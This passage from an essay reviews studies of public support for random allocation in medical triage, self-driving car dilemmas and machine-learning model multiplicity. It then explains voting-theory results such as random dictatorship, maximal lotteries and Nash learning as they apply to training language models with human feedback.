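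The other half read about the same clinic and shortage, but in their version an independent committee of expert physicians would study the nurses' medical histories and select the 500 who would benefit most. Each respondent saw only one method and used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how strongly they agreed that it was appropriate. Average agreement was 37.25 for the lottery and 61.19 for the committee, and the committee scored higher in every country.

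The lottery's average rating ranged from 21.1 in Chile to 62.33 in India. Chileans also gave the committee its lowest rating of any country, 51.25, and Indians gave it the highest, 69.77, so some of the variation probably comes from how readily people agree with anything on a slider. The gap between the two methods' ratings is a better guide, at about 30 points in Chile and 7 in India. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the researchers recruited Chileans through Facebook and the Indian sample was mainly urban.

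In the experiment, the committee had both experts and medical information, while the lottery used neither. Respondents may have wanted the vaccine to go where it would do the most good, or they may have trusted doctors more than a random draw. Nothing in the story suggested that the nurses would benefit equally, and the committee version implied that they wouldn't. The result is therefore strong evidence that people prefer an informed choice to a blind one, but it provides little evidence about what they would want if the committee had no medical reason to choose one nurse over another.

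An average can also hide sharp disagreement. Thomas and colleagues mention a survey by Awad and colleagues in which one large group wanted extensive triage and another wanted none, with patients treated at random or in order of arrival. A score of 37 does not mean that 37% of people accept lotteries or that most people mildly oppose them.

In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,267 people in Switzerland, including lay people, general practitioners and medical students. In one question, a team of consultants has 100 donated kidneys a year for 500 patients. Respondents rated nine ways of allocating the kidneys, including "randomly, e.g., via a lottery", from 1 (totally unjust) to 7 (totally just). They answered similar questions about hospital beds in a flu epidemic and about hip replacements.

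Among lay people, 83.8% rated it fair (5 or above) to give kidneys to the sickest patients first, and 69.5% rated a waiting list fair. Lay people and general practitioners considered a lottery very unfair. These views are nearly the opposite of an influential proposal by the bioethicist Govind Persad and his colleagues, who accept lotteries but reject waiting lists and "sickest first". They argue that waiting lists favour well-off people and are open to corruption, and that treating the sickest first ignores how much patients will benefit.

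One of the nine options combined age, prognosis and drawing lots. For donor kidneys, 72.6% of general practitioners rated this combination fair, although they had a very low opinion of a lottery by itself. They may have liked the age and prognosis criteria enough to overlook the lots, but they evidently didn't think that using chance always makes an allocation unfair.

Ethicists usually recommend lotteries in this more limited role. Thomas and colleagues quote a widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that recommended random allocation for COVID-19 patients "with similar prognoses". A report by the US National Academies also suggested random selection within a priority group if there wasn't enough vaccine for everyone in it. Both proposals consider medical reasons first and use chance only when those reasons don't settle the choice.

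In *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols*, Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and Bouthillier (2023) reviewed public views of such tie-breakers in 20 studies from 2020 to 2022. The studies had consulted the public about intensive care, mostly through surveys. Youth was the most popular tie-breaker. Half of the studies found support for giving younger patients the chance to live through the stages of life that older patients had already had, and 45% found support for age as such. These percentages are shares of studies, so a consultation with 22 participants counts as much as a survey of 1,500.

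Equality came up in eight of the studies, as either a lottery or "first come, first served", and the public preferred first come, first served in three of them. A British survey of 763 people by Wilkinson and colleagues found support for a lottery as a last resort, after age and priority for health workers. In an American consultation with experts and members of the public, one participant accepted a lottery because "we should treat everyone equally at that point". A participant in a British consultation thought a lottery was inappropriate "when it's people lives".

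So even when the patients in the question have equal prognoses, many people want to look for another reason before they turn to chance. This fits quite well with Elster's idea that people prefer "the rituals of reason". But considering age isn't necessarily an empty ritual, because someone who thinks a 25-year-old has a stronger claim than a 70-year-old doesn't regard them as tied, even if their chances of survival are the same.

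The Swiss survey about nuclear waste, in which few respondents accepted a lottery, is less comparable to the medical cases. The lottery would have chosen a site for something nobody wanted nearby, and whole communities would have lost. Sites can also differ in geology and population, so a person might reject the lottery because it could choose a dangerous site, even if they considered a lottery between equally safe sites fair.

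### Why the results differ

The table lists the main differences between the studies. In the experiments, support for random selection tends to fall as the differences between the patients become more important.

| Study | What set the parties apart | Alternatives to chance | Support for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Viehoff | A husband's mild headache | Save either woman | 55% of participants |
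| Kneer and Viehoff | A husband's weekly headaches | Save either woman | 22% of participants |
| Gradwohl and colleagues | One feature, such as age | Save either patient | About 50% of answers |
| *Indecision Modeling* | Age, drinking and dependants | Save either patient | 30% of answers |
| Keren and Teigen, first experiment | Fault against years of life | Save either victim | 17% of participants |
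| Thomas and colleagues | Medical histories | None shown | Average of 37 out of 100 |

Comparing rows can only suggest an explanation, because the studies also differed in their participants, stories and questions. An experiment that changes one detail and assigns participants at random gives much better evidence. In such experiments, a larger extra benefit reduced support for the coin in the snake-bite, ambulance and drone stories. The drop was roughly 30 percentage points or more in the snake-bite and drone stories.

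It is less clear whether people object to a lottery because the two sides have different kinds of claim. The most direct test in matters of life and death is Keren and Teigen's story of the two similar women, and its results depended on whether students could compare it with the original. Reuter and Messerli's *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017) tested the question for personal decisions. It calls a choice hard if a small improvement to one option, such as a 5% discount, doesn't settle it. People were as willing to let a coin decide hard choices as choices between equally good options, and most found a random procedure appropriate for both.

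This goes against Ruth Chang's view that a coin is the wrong way to make a hard choice, or at least against the idea that most people share it. But choosing what to study or which event to attend mainly affects the chooser. In Reuter and Messerli's first experiment, participants named two options that they couldn't rank. After a 5% discount on one option, 38% of those choosing between drinks still couldn't rank them, compared with 51% of those choosing between university courses. If choices are harder when more is at stake, students who called the arguments in the accident story "equally strong" may often have meant that they couldn't compare them.

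The snake-bite results therefore probably overestimate how many people would choose a coin toss when values conflict. Ms Smith and Ms Jones need the same thing for the same reason, and the only difference between them is a headache. People who disagree about whether youth or waiting time should decide who gets a kidney think something important is at stake on each side. Their situation is closer to the accident story or the kidney questions, where fewer people chose the coin.

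Another possible cause of the mixed results is whether the lottery is used to break ties or as the first rule. Thomas and colleagues' lottery ignored the nurses' medical histories from the start, and Krütli and colleagues' lottery gave kidneys to patients regardless of who needed them most. The experiments usually used chance to choose between patients whom the story had already made similar. The general practitioners' approval of the combined method also seems to support this explanation.

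But none of these studies randomly assigned people to consider a lottery as a first rule or as a tie-breaker, so this remains a conjecture. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the coin in Keren and Teigen's accident story was a tie-breaker and most students refused it. A direct test would be easy to add to Thomas and colleagues' survey. A third group could read that the committee had chosen 400 nurses on medical grounds, couldn't rank the next 200 and planned to draw lots for the last 100 doses.

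Wording affects the answers, as Keren and Teigen showed with the phrase "a random device", and it may help to explain why participants often accepted random allocation of ventilators. But it doesn't explain the contrast between the snake-bite stories and the vaccine survey. Kneer and Viehoff described a coin, and even said which way Sally would go on heads, yet a majority still supported using it. Thomas and colleagues described a fairly dignified draw, with shuffled names and no coin, and it got an average of 37. If people disliked coins only because they seem frivolous, the coin should have received less support than the draw.

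Another possible explanation for the mixed results is that the lottery was compared with different alternatives. Sally's alternatives were to save one woman or the other, and since only a mild headache distinguished them, she had little reason to prefer either. Krütli and colleagues' respondents could compare the lottery with treating the sickest first. People may prefer a lottery to an arbitrary choice but still rate it below a principle they find attractive. Thomas and colleagues showed each respondent only one method, so the lottery's low score in that study can't be due to a better option shown alongside it, although respondents could presumably think of one themselves.

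The results may also depend on whether people were asked to choose between options or to rate them. Someone who dislikes all three of Sally's options may still choose the coin as the least bad, yet might rate it low for acceptability. A majority for the coin in one study and a low average rating in another could therefore come from people with the same opinion. This is also a conjecture, and testing it would require having the same people choose between the options and rate each one. The difference matters for a hospital because patients who lose a draw will probably judge it by how acceptable they find it, whatever the alternatives were.

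## What people want when a machine makes the decision

In most of the experiments described so far, a person decided who would be saved. The designers of an AI system instead choose a rule before any case comes up, and the system applies it to everyone. Researchers have mostly studied what the public wants from such rules by asking about self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine dispute

Edmond Awad and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the largest of these studies, an online game called the Moral Machine. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reported in 2018 that about 2.3 million volunteers had judged nearly 40 million scenarios. In each scenario, a self-driving car couldn't avoid killing somebody, and the player chose whether it stayed on course or swerved. Players tended to save people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.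 They also favoured law-abiding pedestrians, women, fit people and people of high social status.

Players had no way to say that the car should ignore a victim's sex or status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) thought this made the game a poor guide to how people want cars to behave. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler versions of the questions. One group had to choose between a car that kills men to save women and a car that kills women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save the women. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

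A forced choice can therefore make a slight leaning, or even a bias that people would disown, look like a policy preference. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the game in which players must choose between black and white victims. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. *Indecision Modeling* found a milder form of this problem in choices about which patient should get a kidney. People who would have chosen a coin flip still leaned towards one patient when they had to pick.

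Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agreed that the method affects the answers but objected to the wording of the new option, a car that treats everyone equally. The other two options mention killing, and this one doesn't. It would be just as accurate to say that the car will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had already tested a less flattering description of equal treatment on 843 Americans. It said the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option on the questions about gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues point out that on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording. A small majority (53.1%) now wanted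 the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, players could open a page with a slider for each of nine features. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, so a player who wanted the car to ignore age could leave it in the middle. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status. Most players wanted the car to take into account age and whether people were obeying the law.

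The sliders have a weakness too, because each one started at a position estimated from the player's own forced choices, which may have influenced where it ended up. The middle position is also ambiguous, since a player might choose it because she believes age must never count or because she doesn't care. Still, both teams found that most people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. They disagree most clearly about age, and a later study co-written by Bigman suggests that Awad and colleagues were closer to the truth.

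### Equal treatment, random choice and doing nothing

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people who choose "equal treatment" for self-driving cars mostly want impartiality. The researchers take the idea from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration doesn't influence it. Designers who follow this definition know what the car must ignore, but they still need a rule for where it should go.

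Suppose the brakes fail, and the car is heading for a woman but could swerve and hit a man instead. A random choice gives each a 50% chance of survival. If the car does nothing, the woman certainly dies. That is still impartial, because the outcome depends on her position rather than her sex, but it doesn't give her an equal chance. The car's software could also alternate, killing whoever is ahead in one accident and whoever is to the side in the next, much like Henning's quota for hospital patients.

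The rules differ even more when the groups are unequal. With three people ahead and one to the side, a car that does nothing kills three, a car that saves the most lives kills one, and a car that chooses at random kills two on average. Paulo and colleagues also describe a car that will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, killing only the child, or right, killing only the mother. Doing nothing would be impartial but would kill both when one could be saved. A better rule is to exclude that option, then choose at random between left and right. Bioethicists likewise recommended lotteries only for patients with similar prognoses.

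Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine versions of an accident to find out which impartial rule they prefer. The car had to kill either a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, or a child or an elderly person. In each version, participants could choose the victim or take one impartial option, which was either doing nothing, choosing at random or alternating. They chose doing nothing 76% of the time when it was offered, random choice 67% and alternating 61%.

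Paulo and colleagues conclude that inaction is the most attractive rule, perhaps because it doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill. Doing nothing did draw more people away from choosing a victim than a random choice did, but no participant saw two impartial rules in the same question, so the results don't show that people would pick inaction over a random choice. Randomness also had considerable support. Two-thirds of the answers favoured a random choice when it was available, compared with the 17% to 31% of Keren and Teigen's students who chose a coin toss in the basic accident story.

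The kind of victim affected participants' choices more than the rule did. Participants took the impartial option in about 90% of the questions about gender and 74% of those about status, but only 41% of those about age. In the rest of the age questions, they saved the child. Bigman and Gray had found much more support for ignoring age, with 77% for "treat equally" and 61% for the wording that mentioned killing. Paulo and colleagues warn that the results are hard to compare, because the earlier studies asked directly about equal treatment while their own offered specific rules such as doing nothing. But support fell as the description became more concrete, just as it did when Keren and Teigen replaced "an equal chance" with "toss a coin". Some people who say they want young and old treated equally probably haven't pictured a car killing a child as a result.

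People don't always distinguish between inaction and chance. The website Robohub polled its readers about a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of them wearing a helmet. The most popular answer, with 45%, was that the car should brake and do nothing else, leaving to chance which rider it hit. Another 10% chose the rider without a helmet and 2% the rider with one. Braking isn't a lottery as defined here, because nobody knows the odds. Readers who chose it may have wanted luck to settle the matter without anyone arranging a draw.

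A machine probably can't "do nothing" the way a startled driver can, because its designers decide in advance that it won't swerve. The researcher Sebastian Krügel argues that self-driving cars distribute risk between road users even in ordinary traffic, and that a simple rule such as hitting the brakes can't avoid the ethical questions this raises. In a representative German survey, participants preferred manoeuvres that differed significantly from mere collision avoidance, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others.

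For other AI systems, doing nothing may not be neutral. A hospital that leaves a kidney unallocated wastes it. When a chatbot refuses a controversial request, the people who think it should refuse get what they want. People's preference for inaction in car accidents therefore doesn't help much with most value conflicts, whereas a random choice is available in all of them.

### Equal chances for one person and for many

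Some people want a car to give equal chances even to groups of different sizes. In *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?*, Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) ran three experiments on crashes in which a car can save either one life or many. They report support for a 50:50 rule, which gives passengers and pedestrians the same chance of survival before the crash. They found that this support persisted when they described the choice differently and when they offered other rules based on probabilities.

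The 50:50 rule can lead to more deaths. If a car must choose between saving one passenger and saving five pedestrians, one person dies if it always saves the larger group, but an average of three die if it follows the 50:50 rule. People who still favour the rule agree with Taurek, who said he would toss a coin to choose between saving a small group and a large one.

The rule was less popular in a similar American survey, *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021). An empty self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two others on the opposite pavement, and participants could choose which or leave it to a random draw with equal odds. Of the 389 participants, 67.6% chose to kill the one and 30.6% chose the draw. Bigman and Gray found a similar pattern, since equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about the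 number of lives.

The difference may be due to who was at risk. Matros and colleagues set passengers against pedestrians, and people may think it unfair to program a car for or against its own passengers. In the other survey the car was empty and all three people at risk were bystanders, so participants had little to compare except numbers. Support for a rule can also be robust without a majority, and about three in ten people, a substantial minority, chose a random draw even though it raises the expected number of deaths.

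Bodenschatz and colleagues also tested whether people would randomise when it had real consequences. German students did a tedious task and earned an average of €8.70. In each group of four, one student had to choose between cancelling one other member's pay, cancelling the pay of the remaining two, and letting the computer draw between these outcomes at equal odds. Of the 50 students who made this decision for real, 46% chose the draw and 48% cancelled one person's pay. Of another 52 students who made it hypothetically, 35% chose the draw.

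With groups this small, the difference between 46% and 35% could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that real stakes make people more willing to randomise. But it does weaken the suspicion that people support random choice only when nothing is at stake. The students knew they would find out who had lost the money, so they couldn't have chosen the draw to stay ignorant of the result. When 72 other students judged the morality of the three decisions, half gave the most points to the draw and 46% to cancelling one person's pay. So at least some people seem to randomise because they think it is right, not just to avoid a decision.

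Losing an hour's wages isn't like losing one's life, and the students who chose the draw weren't risking their own pay. Bodenschatz and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that patients in Pennsylvania who lost a hospital lottery for remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug, still supported the system. Evidence from people who have actually lost a draw is much rarer than surveys of people who imagine one.

### When equally accurate models disagree

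Support for random selection was much lower in a survey about more ordinary uses of AI. Developers can often train several models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, which is called **model multiplicity**. One model might recommend approving an applicant's loan while another would refuse it, so the result depends on which model the bank happened to choose. Jain and colleagues proposed a weighted draw for people about whom the models disagree. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked the public what it would prefer in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*.

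In a first survey, 199 people rated possible uses of AI by how much was at stake and how far each decision had an objectively right answer. The researchers then chose eight varied tasks, including finding tumours on scans, selecting taxpayers for an audit, removing fake reviews and upgrading airline passengers. In the main survey, 358 Americans learned what model multiplicity is, and each read about one of these tasks. They then saw eight pairs of methods for handling a disagreement between two models and chose one from each pair. Some methods had a small drawback, such as a longer wait or a slightly higher fare.

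| If the two models disagree | How often people chose it when it was offered |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | About 60% |
| Give the person the better outcome | About 58% |
| Keep using the original model | About 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | About 33% |
| Choose the outcome at random | 28% |

Participants preferred random choice least, although the difference between random choice and giving everyone the worse outcome wasn't statistically significant. Before seeing the list of methods, they answered an open question about what to do when the models disagreed. Of the 358 participants, 244 suggested a human decision and only 10 suggested chance.

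Meyer and colleagues think this conflicts with the philosophical view that lotteries are a fair way to allocate scarce goods. But few of the eight tasks involve scarce goods. If two models disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, the hospital can order another test, and tossing a coin would be reckless. Removing a review doesn't make room for somebody else's. Broome's argument doesn't recommend a lottery in these cases, so the public's dislike of lotteries there isn't evidence against his view.

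The airline tasks are closer to what he had in mind, because seats are limited. Of the 10 people who suggested chance without prompting, five had read about upgrades and two about rebooking passengers from an overfull flight. Scarcity seems to make a lottery easier to think of, but only five of the 46 people in the upgrade group suggested one, while 22 suggested a human decision.

People's preference for keeping the original model is more surprising. When the models disagree about someone, that person can't predict the result in either case, and an arbitrary choice of model is no better informed than a coin toss. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a single model may seem more predictable and accountable. It presumably gives the same person the same answer every time, and a bank can at least say which facts about the applicant led to that answer. This fits Keren and Teigen's view that people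 care more about reasons than about equal chances, even when the reasons depend heavily on luck.

Each participant read about a single hospital, company or agency, so the survey left out the risk that many employers using the same model would reject the same people. People who considered that risk might rate random selection higher.

The most popular method, referring cases to an expert when models disagree, can also leave the expert with too many cases. In one well-known dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, equally good models gave conflicting predictions for 44% of the people in one analysis and 69% in another. Sending all of those cases to an expert would remove most of the reason for using a model. Participants may also have assumed that the expert would find a good reason for the decision, but the expert could be no more able than the models to settle the case. Meyer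 and colleagues suggest training a more complex model first and referring only the cases that remain unclear.

Learning about model multiplicity did not change how fair participants thought the systems were overall. They became slightly less confident that the decisions would be good and fair, but slightly more willing to see AI used for the task. They objected more to the idea of settling decisions openly by chance than to the arbitrariness they had just learned about.

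### How language models handle the same choice

Language models seem even more reluctant than the public to use chance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on kidney allocation questions from earlier studies of human participants. In one experiment, the two patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times, and the paper compared its answers with the public's.

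The models mostly agreed with the majority of people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first. They agreed less reliably about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer of them. The models differed most from people in how much their answers varied. About 17% of people's answers went to the less popular patient in a question, compared with 0.2% to 6% for eight of the models.

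This comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the human answers came from many different people, whereas each model answered repeatedly. One person who answered the same question 60 times might be just as consistent. But if hospitals everywhere consulted the same model, its consistency would mean that patients whom a sizeable minority of the public would have chosen lost almost every time, which is the effect of training described in the kidney example at the start.

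The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they had the option, while people in *Indecision Modeling* did so in about 30% of their answers. The researchers then fine-tuned models on a small number of human decisions, adjusting only a small set of parameters. This often brought the models' choices closer to the public's and made them express indecision more often. The fine-tuned models still did not fully reproduce how people's uncertainty varies from case to case, so a model could learn to suggest a coin more often without learning when people would want one. All nine models have successors, which may behave differently.

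A model could give more human-like answers in two ways, with different implications for the hospital. If the model recommends a coin flip, the hospital can accept or reject that advice. If it recommends the younger patient in 60% of conversations and the other patient in the rest, it in effect runs a weighted lottery between the public's views. But the hospital sees only a confident recommendation, and neither the doctors nor the patients know that a second request might have produced the opposite one. If the case for lotteries depends on an open procedure with stated odds, it doesn't support matching the spread of public opinion in this way.

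It's also unclear whether a model should imitate people's decisions to flip a coin. Many people who choose a coin are leaning towards one of the patients, so a model trained on their answers would learn how often they wanted a coin but not whether they had a good reason.

### Whether findings about human deciders transfer

The closest comparison between human and machine decisions comes from a scenario that Bodenschatz and colleagues adapted from Keren and Teigen's kidney experiment. An algorithm must send the only available specialist to one of two COVID-19 patients. One is 50 and has a 75% chance of survival, and the other is 59 and has an 85% chance. Of 372 Americans, 51.1% wanted the algorithm to choose at random, 32.0% wanted it to save the older patient and 16.9% the younger one. In Keren and Teigen's version, where the older patient was 57, 26.3% of students chose a coin toss.

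People accepted chance about twice as often from the machine as from the doctor, but wording alone could explain the whole difference. The American participants chose "a random draw", not a coin toss, and Keren and Teigen's own students were more than twice as likely to accept "a random device" as a coin. The participants also came from different countries, were much older on average than students, and answered during a pandemic. To isolate the effect of the machine, the experiment would have needed a second group that read about a human doctor making the same draw.

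People might accept a lottery more readily from a machine than from a person, or less readily. Bodenschatz and colleagues argue that machines are better suited to lotteries. A person may cheat when tossing a coin, or be unable to prove that she didn't, while a machine can draw instantly and leave a record for others to check. But people may expect more than a random answer from a machine. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the mention of machine learning makes people think there must be some way to "learn" the best allocation, so choosing by chance looks like a failure to try. They also cite research in which people lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake that they would have forgiven in a person.

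The alternatives to chance may matter more than who or what makes the draw. In Paulo and colleagues' study, the only alternative to a random choice was a car that picked its victims by sex, age or status. In Meyer and colleagues' survey, participants could often choose a human expert instead. People may accept chance as a way to stop a machine from judging whose life is worth more, but not as a substitute for a person's judgment. This fits Keren and Teigen's finding that participants rated the coin higher when the doctor was related to one of the patients. It can't be the full explanation, because Meyer and colleagues' participants also preferred the original model's answer to a random one, and neither option involved a human.

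Keren and Teigen's students and the participants in the car studies also answered different kinds of question. The students considered what a doctor should do for two particular patients, given the doctors' arguments. Bigman and Gray, and Paulo and colleagues, asked how cars should be programmed, so their participants chose a policy for people they knew almost nothing about. A policy has to cover many accidents, which makes it easier to see that always sparing one sex would be unfair. People who choose a policy are also further removed from the deaths that follow, since a car's designers may never learn which accidents their random number generator decided, while a doctor who tosses a coin sees the result.

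The question about policies is probably more relevant to AI alignment, since designers choose rules and not individual outcomes. The car studies therefore give some reason to expect more support for chance in AI systems than the experiments with doctors suggest, at least when the alternative is to rank people by personal features. They are much weaker evidence about conflicts in which each side defends a principle. Bigman and Gray's participants agreed that a car should ignore whether somebody is a man or a woman, but people do not agree on whether a hospital should ignore a patient's age or how many years she has waited.

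## What voting theory proves about random rules for training AI

A hospital's AI system has to follow some rule about whether to consider a patient's age, even if people never agree on one. Voting theory, also called social choice theory, studies procedures that turn many people's preferences into one decision and proves which properties each procedure has. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) treats training a language model as such a procedure. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so training it on people's preferences turns those preferences into a lottery over answers. Developers who train a model this way are using a voting rule, even if they didn't mean to.

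### Drawing one voter

The simplest random voting rule is **random dictatorship**. Everyone writes their favourite option on a ballot, an official draws one ballot at random, and the option on it wins. In the kidney example, "younger first" would win 60% of the time and "longest wait first" 40%, the same odds as the weighted draw between rules. Each group's favourite has a chance of winning in proportion to the group's size, however much other people dislike it. If everyone has the same favourite, it is certain to win.

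Random dictatorship also gives voters no reason to lie. A ballot counts only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome, so a voter can't do better than to name her real favourite. Voting theorists call a rule with this property **strategyproof**. The property could matter for AI training, because people who want to influence a widely used system may exaggerate their views.

In *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that random dictatorship is, in a sense, the only reasonable rule that is strategyproof. "Reasonable" here means that an option never wins if everyone prefers some other option to it. The result depends on four assumptions:

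- There are at least three options.
- Voters may rank the options in any order, without ties.
- The rule uses only these rankings.
- Voters judge a lottery by its expected utility, and honesty must be their best policy whatever utilities lie behind their rankings.

Gibbard's theorem doesn't require every ballot to have the same chance of being drawn. Even an ordinary dictatorship counts, because it is a draw in which one person's ballot is certain to be picked. The case for giving everyone the same chance therefore has to rest on fairness.

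The first assumption also excludes the simplest value conflicts, those with only two options. A majority vote is strategyproof for these too, since voting for the option you like less can only help it win. If the dispute is only between "younger first" and "longest wait first", the hospital doesn't need a random draw to get honest votes.

### A lottery that no other lottery beats

A **maximal lottery** starts from majority votes between pairs of options. Suppose an AI system can answer a question in three ways, and people rank the answers like this:

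| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | a, then b, then c |
| 35% | b, then c, then a |
| 25% | c, then a, then b |

A majority prefers answer a to answer b by 65% to 35%, a margin of 30 points. Majorities also prefer b to c by 50 points (75% to 25%) and c to a by 20 points (60% to 40%). These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent, so whichever answer the system gives, a majority would prefer a different one. Voting theorists call this a **Condorcet cycle**, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in the 18th century.

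In their 2026 review of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain that a maximal lottery sets odds for the three answers, so it doesn't have to break the cycle at an arbitrary point. Two lotteries can be compared by drawing one answer from each and counting how many voters prefer each answer to the other. A lottery is maximal if, against every other lottery, at least as many voters on average prefer its answer as prefer the other lottery's.

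Let *p*_a, *p*_b and *p*_c be the chances that a lottery gives the three answers. Its average margin, in points, is:

- 20*p*_c − 30*p*_b against a rival that always gives a
- 30*p*_a − 50*p*_c against a rival that always gives b
- 50*p*_b − 20*p*_a against a rival that always gives c

None of these can be negative if the lottery is maximal. In this example they must all be zero, because a lottery always ties with itself. So *p*_b is two-thirds of *p*_c, and *p*_a is five-thirds of *p*_c. Since the chances add up to 100%, they are 50% for a, 20% for b and 30% for c.

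Random dictatorship would choose a, b and c with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Answer b does much worse in the maximal lottery, even though more than a third of people like it best. When three answers form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Answer a gets half of the probability because b beats c so heavily. This would be hard to explain to somebody who supports b.

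Maximal lotteries do have several mathematical advantages, however. One always exists, there is usually only one, and a computer can find it efficiently. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no ordinary voting rule satisfies all of a short list of attractive conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt (2020) that only maximal lotteries satisfy versions of these conditions for random rules.

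If one option beats every other option head to head, a maximal lottery picks it with certainty. In the kidney example, it always picks "younger first", and would even if the public split 51–49. It therefore doesn't help anyone who wants a lottery so that the same 40% don't lose every time. With an exact 50–50 split, every lottery is maximal, so even then the rule doesn't require a fair coin flip.

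Gibbard's theorem implies that voters can sometimes gain by lying under maximal lotteries. Suppose there are 20 voters, with 8, 7 and 5 in the three groups above, and one of the five whose favorite is c claims to prefer a to c. Then c's lead over a falls from four votes to two, and the maximal lottery becomes about 56% for a, 11% for b and 33% for c. Her lie nearly halves the chance of b, her least favorite, and raises the chance of c. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would cut the chance of c from 25% to 20%. But to plan the lie, she would need to know roughly how everyone else would vote.

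### Why standard training can overrule a majority

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries as a replacement for standard RLHF, which they think handles disagreement badly. Their argument relies on a link between RLHF and the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Under this rule, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option, and the option with the most points wins.

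Halpern and colleagues present a proof that the reward model in RLHF ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. When the scores fit the raters' comparisons as well as possible, the share of comparisons each answer is predicted to win equals the share it actually won. An answer that wins more often against the alternatives therefore gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

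The colour example in *Jackpot!* shows how this can go against a majority. Two of five people like red best, then green, then blue. The other three like blue best, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so further training pushes the language model to answer "red" almost every time. Without green, which everybody ranks below red, blue would win by three points to two.

The researchers tested this on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They generated 2,048 comparisons from imaginary people with these rankings, then trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with a method that approximates a maximal lottery. The RLHF copy almost always answered "red", and the other almost always answered "blue". When the researchers removed green as an option, both copies answered "blue". When the imaginary people's opinions formed a perfectly balanced cycle,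 the maximal-lottery copy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF copy always answered "green", even though the preferences didn't favour it. These results confirm the mathematics for one question with three one-word answers, but don't show how the method would handle real disagreements about values.

It's also debatable whether RLHF gets the colour example wrong. Red is nobody's last choice, while two of the five like blue least. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers acceptable to many people over answers with strong but narrower support, and that critics think this rewards blandness. A hospital might reasonably want a rule that few people hate, even if a narrow majority would prefer another.

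This defence is weaker in the cycle. There, b wins 55% of its comparisons on average, a wins 52.5% and c wins 42.5%. Standard RLHF would therefore push the model towards b almost every time, although 65% of people prefer a to b and the maximal lottery gives b the lowest chance. Some developers replace the raters' split on each pair with a single majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces another voting rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. In the cycle each answer wins one, so all three tie.

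### Nash learning from human feedback

The method that approximates a maximal lottery belongs to a family called **Nash learning from human feedback**. Developers don't give each answer a score of its own. They use a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and they train the language model to compete against a rival, typically a version of itself. Both answer the same question, and the language model does better the more likely a person is to prefer its answer. The aim is to find

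max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where π is the language model's odds over answers, π′ is the rival's, and P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its odds. In the cycle, a model that always answered a would lose to a rival that always answered c. Only the 50–20–30 lottery has no such weakness.

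Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning's objective leads to a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two answers pick either one equally often. Halpern and colleagues add that the two match only when the question is fixed, the list of answers is finite and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers normally use such a penalty, which pulls the odds towards those of the original model. A company that used Nash learning therefore couldn't promise the public odds of exactly 50%, 20% and 30%.

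Near-duplicate answers cause another difficulty, because language models can phrase the same answer in many ways. Exact copies of an answer make no difference to a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near copies can affect it, however close they are. Random dictatorship seems less vulnerable. If a third of people want the system to refuse a request, the chance of a refusal is one-third, regardless of how many wordings of a refusal are on the list.

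### What rankings leave out

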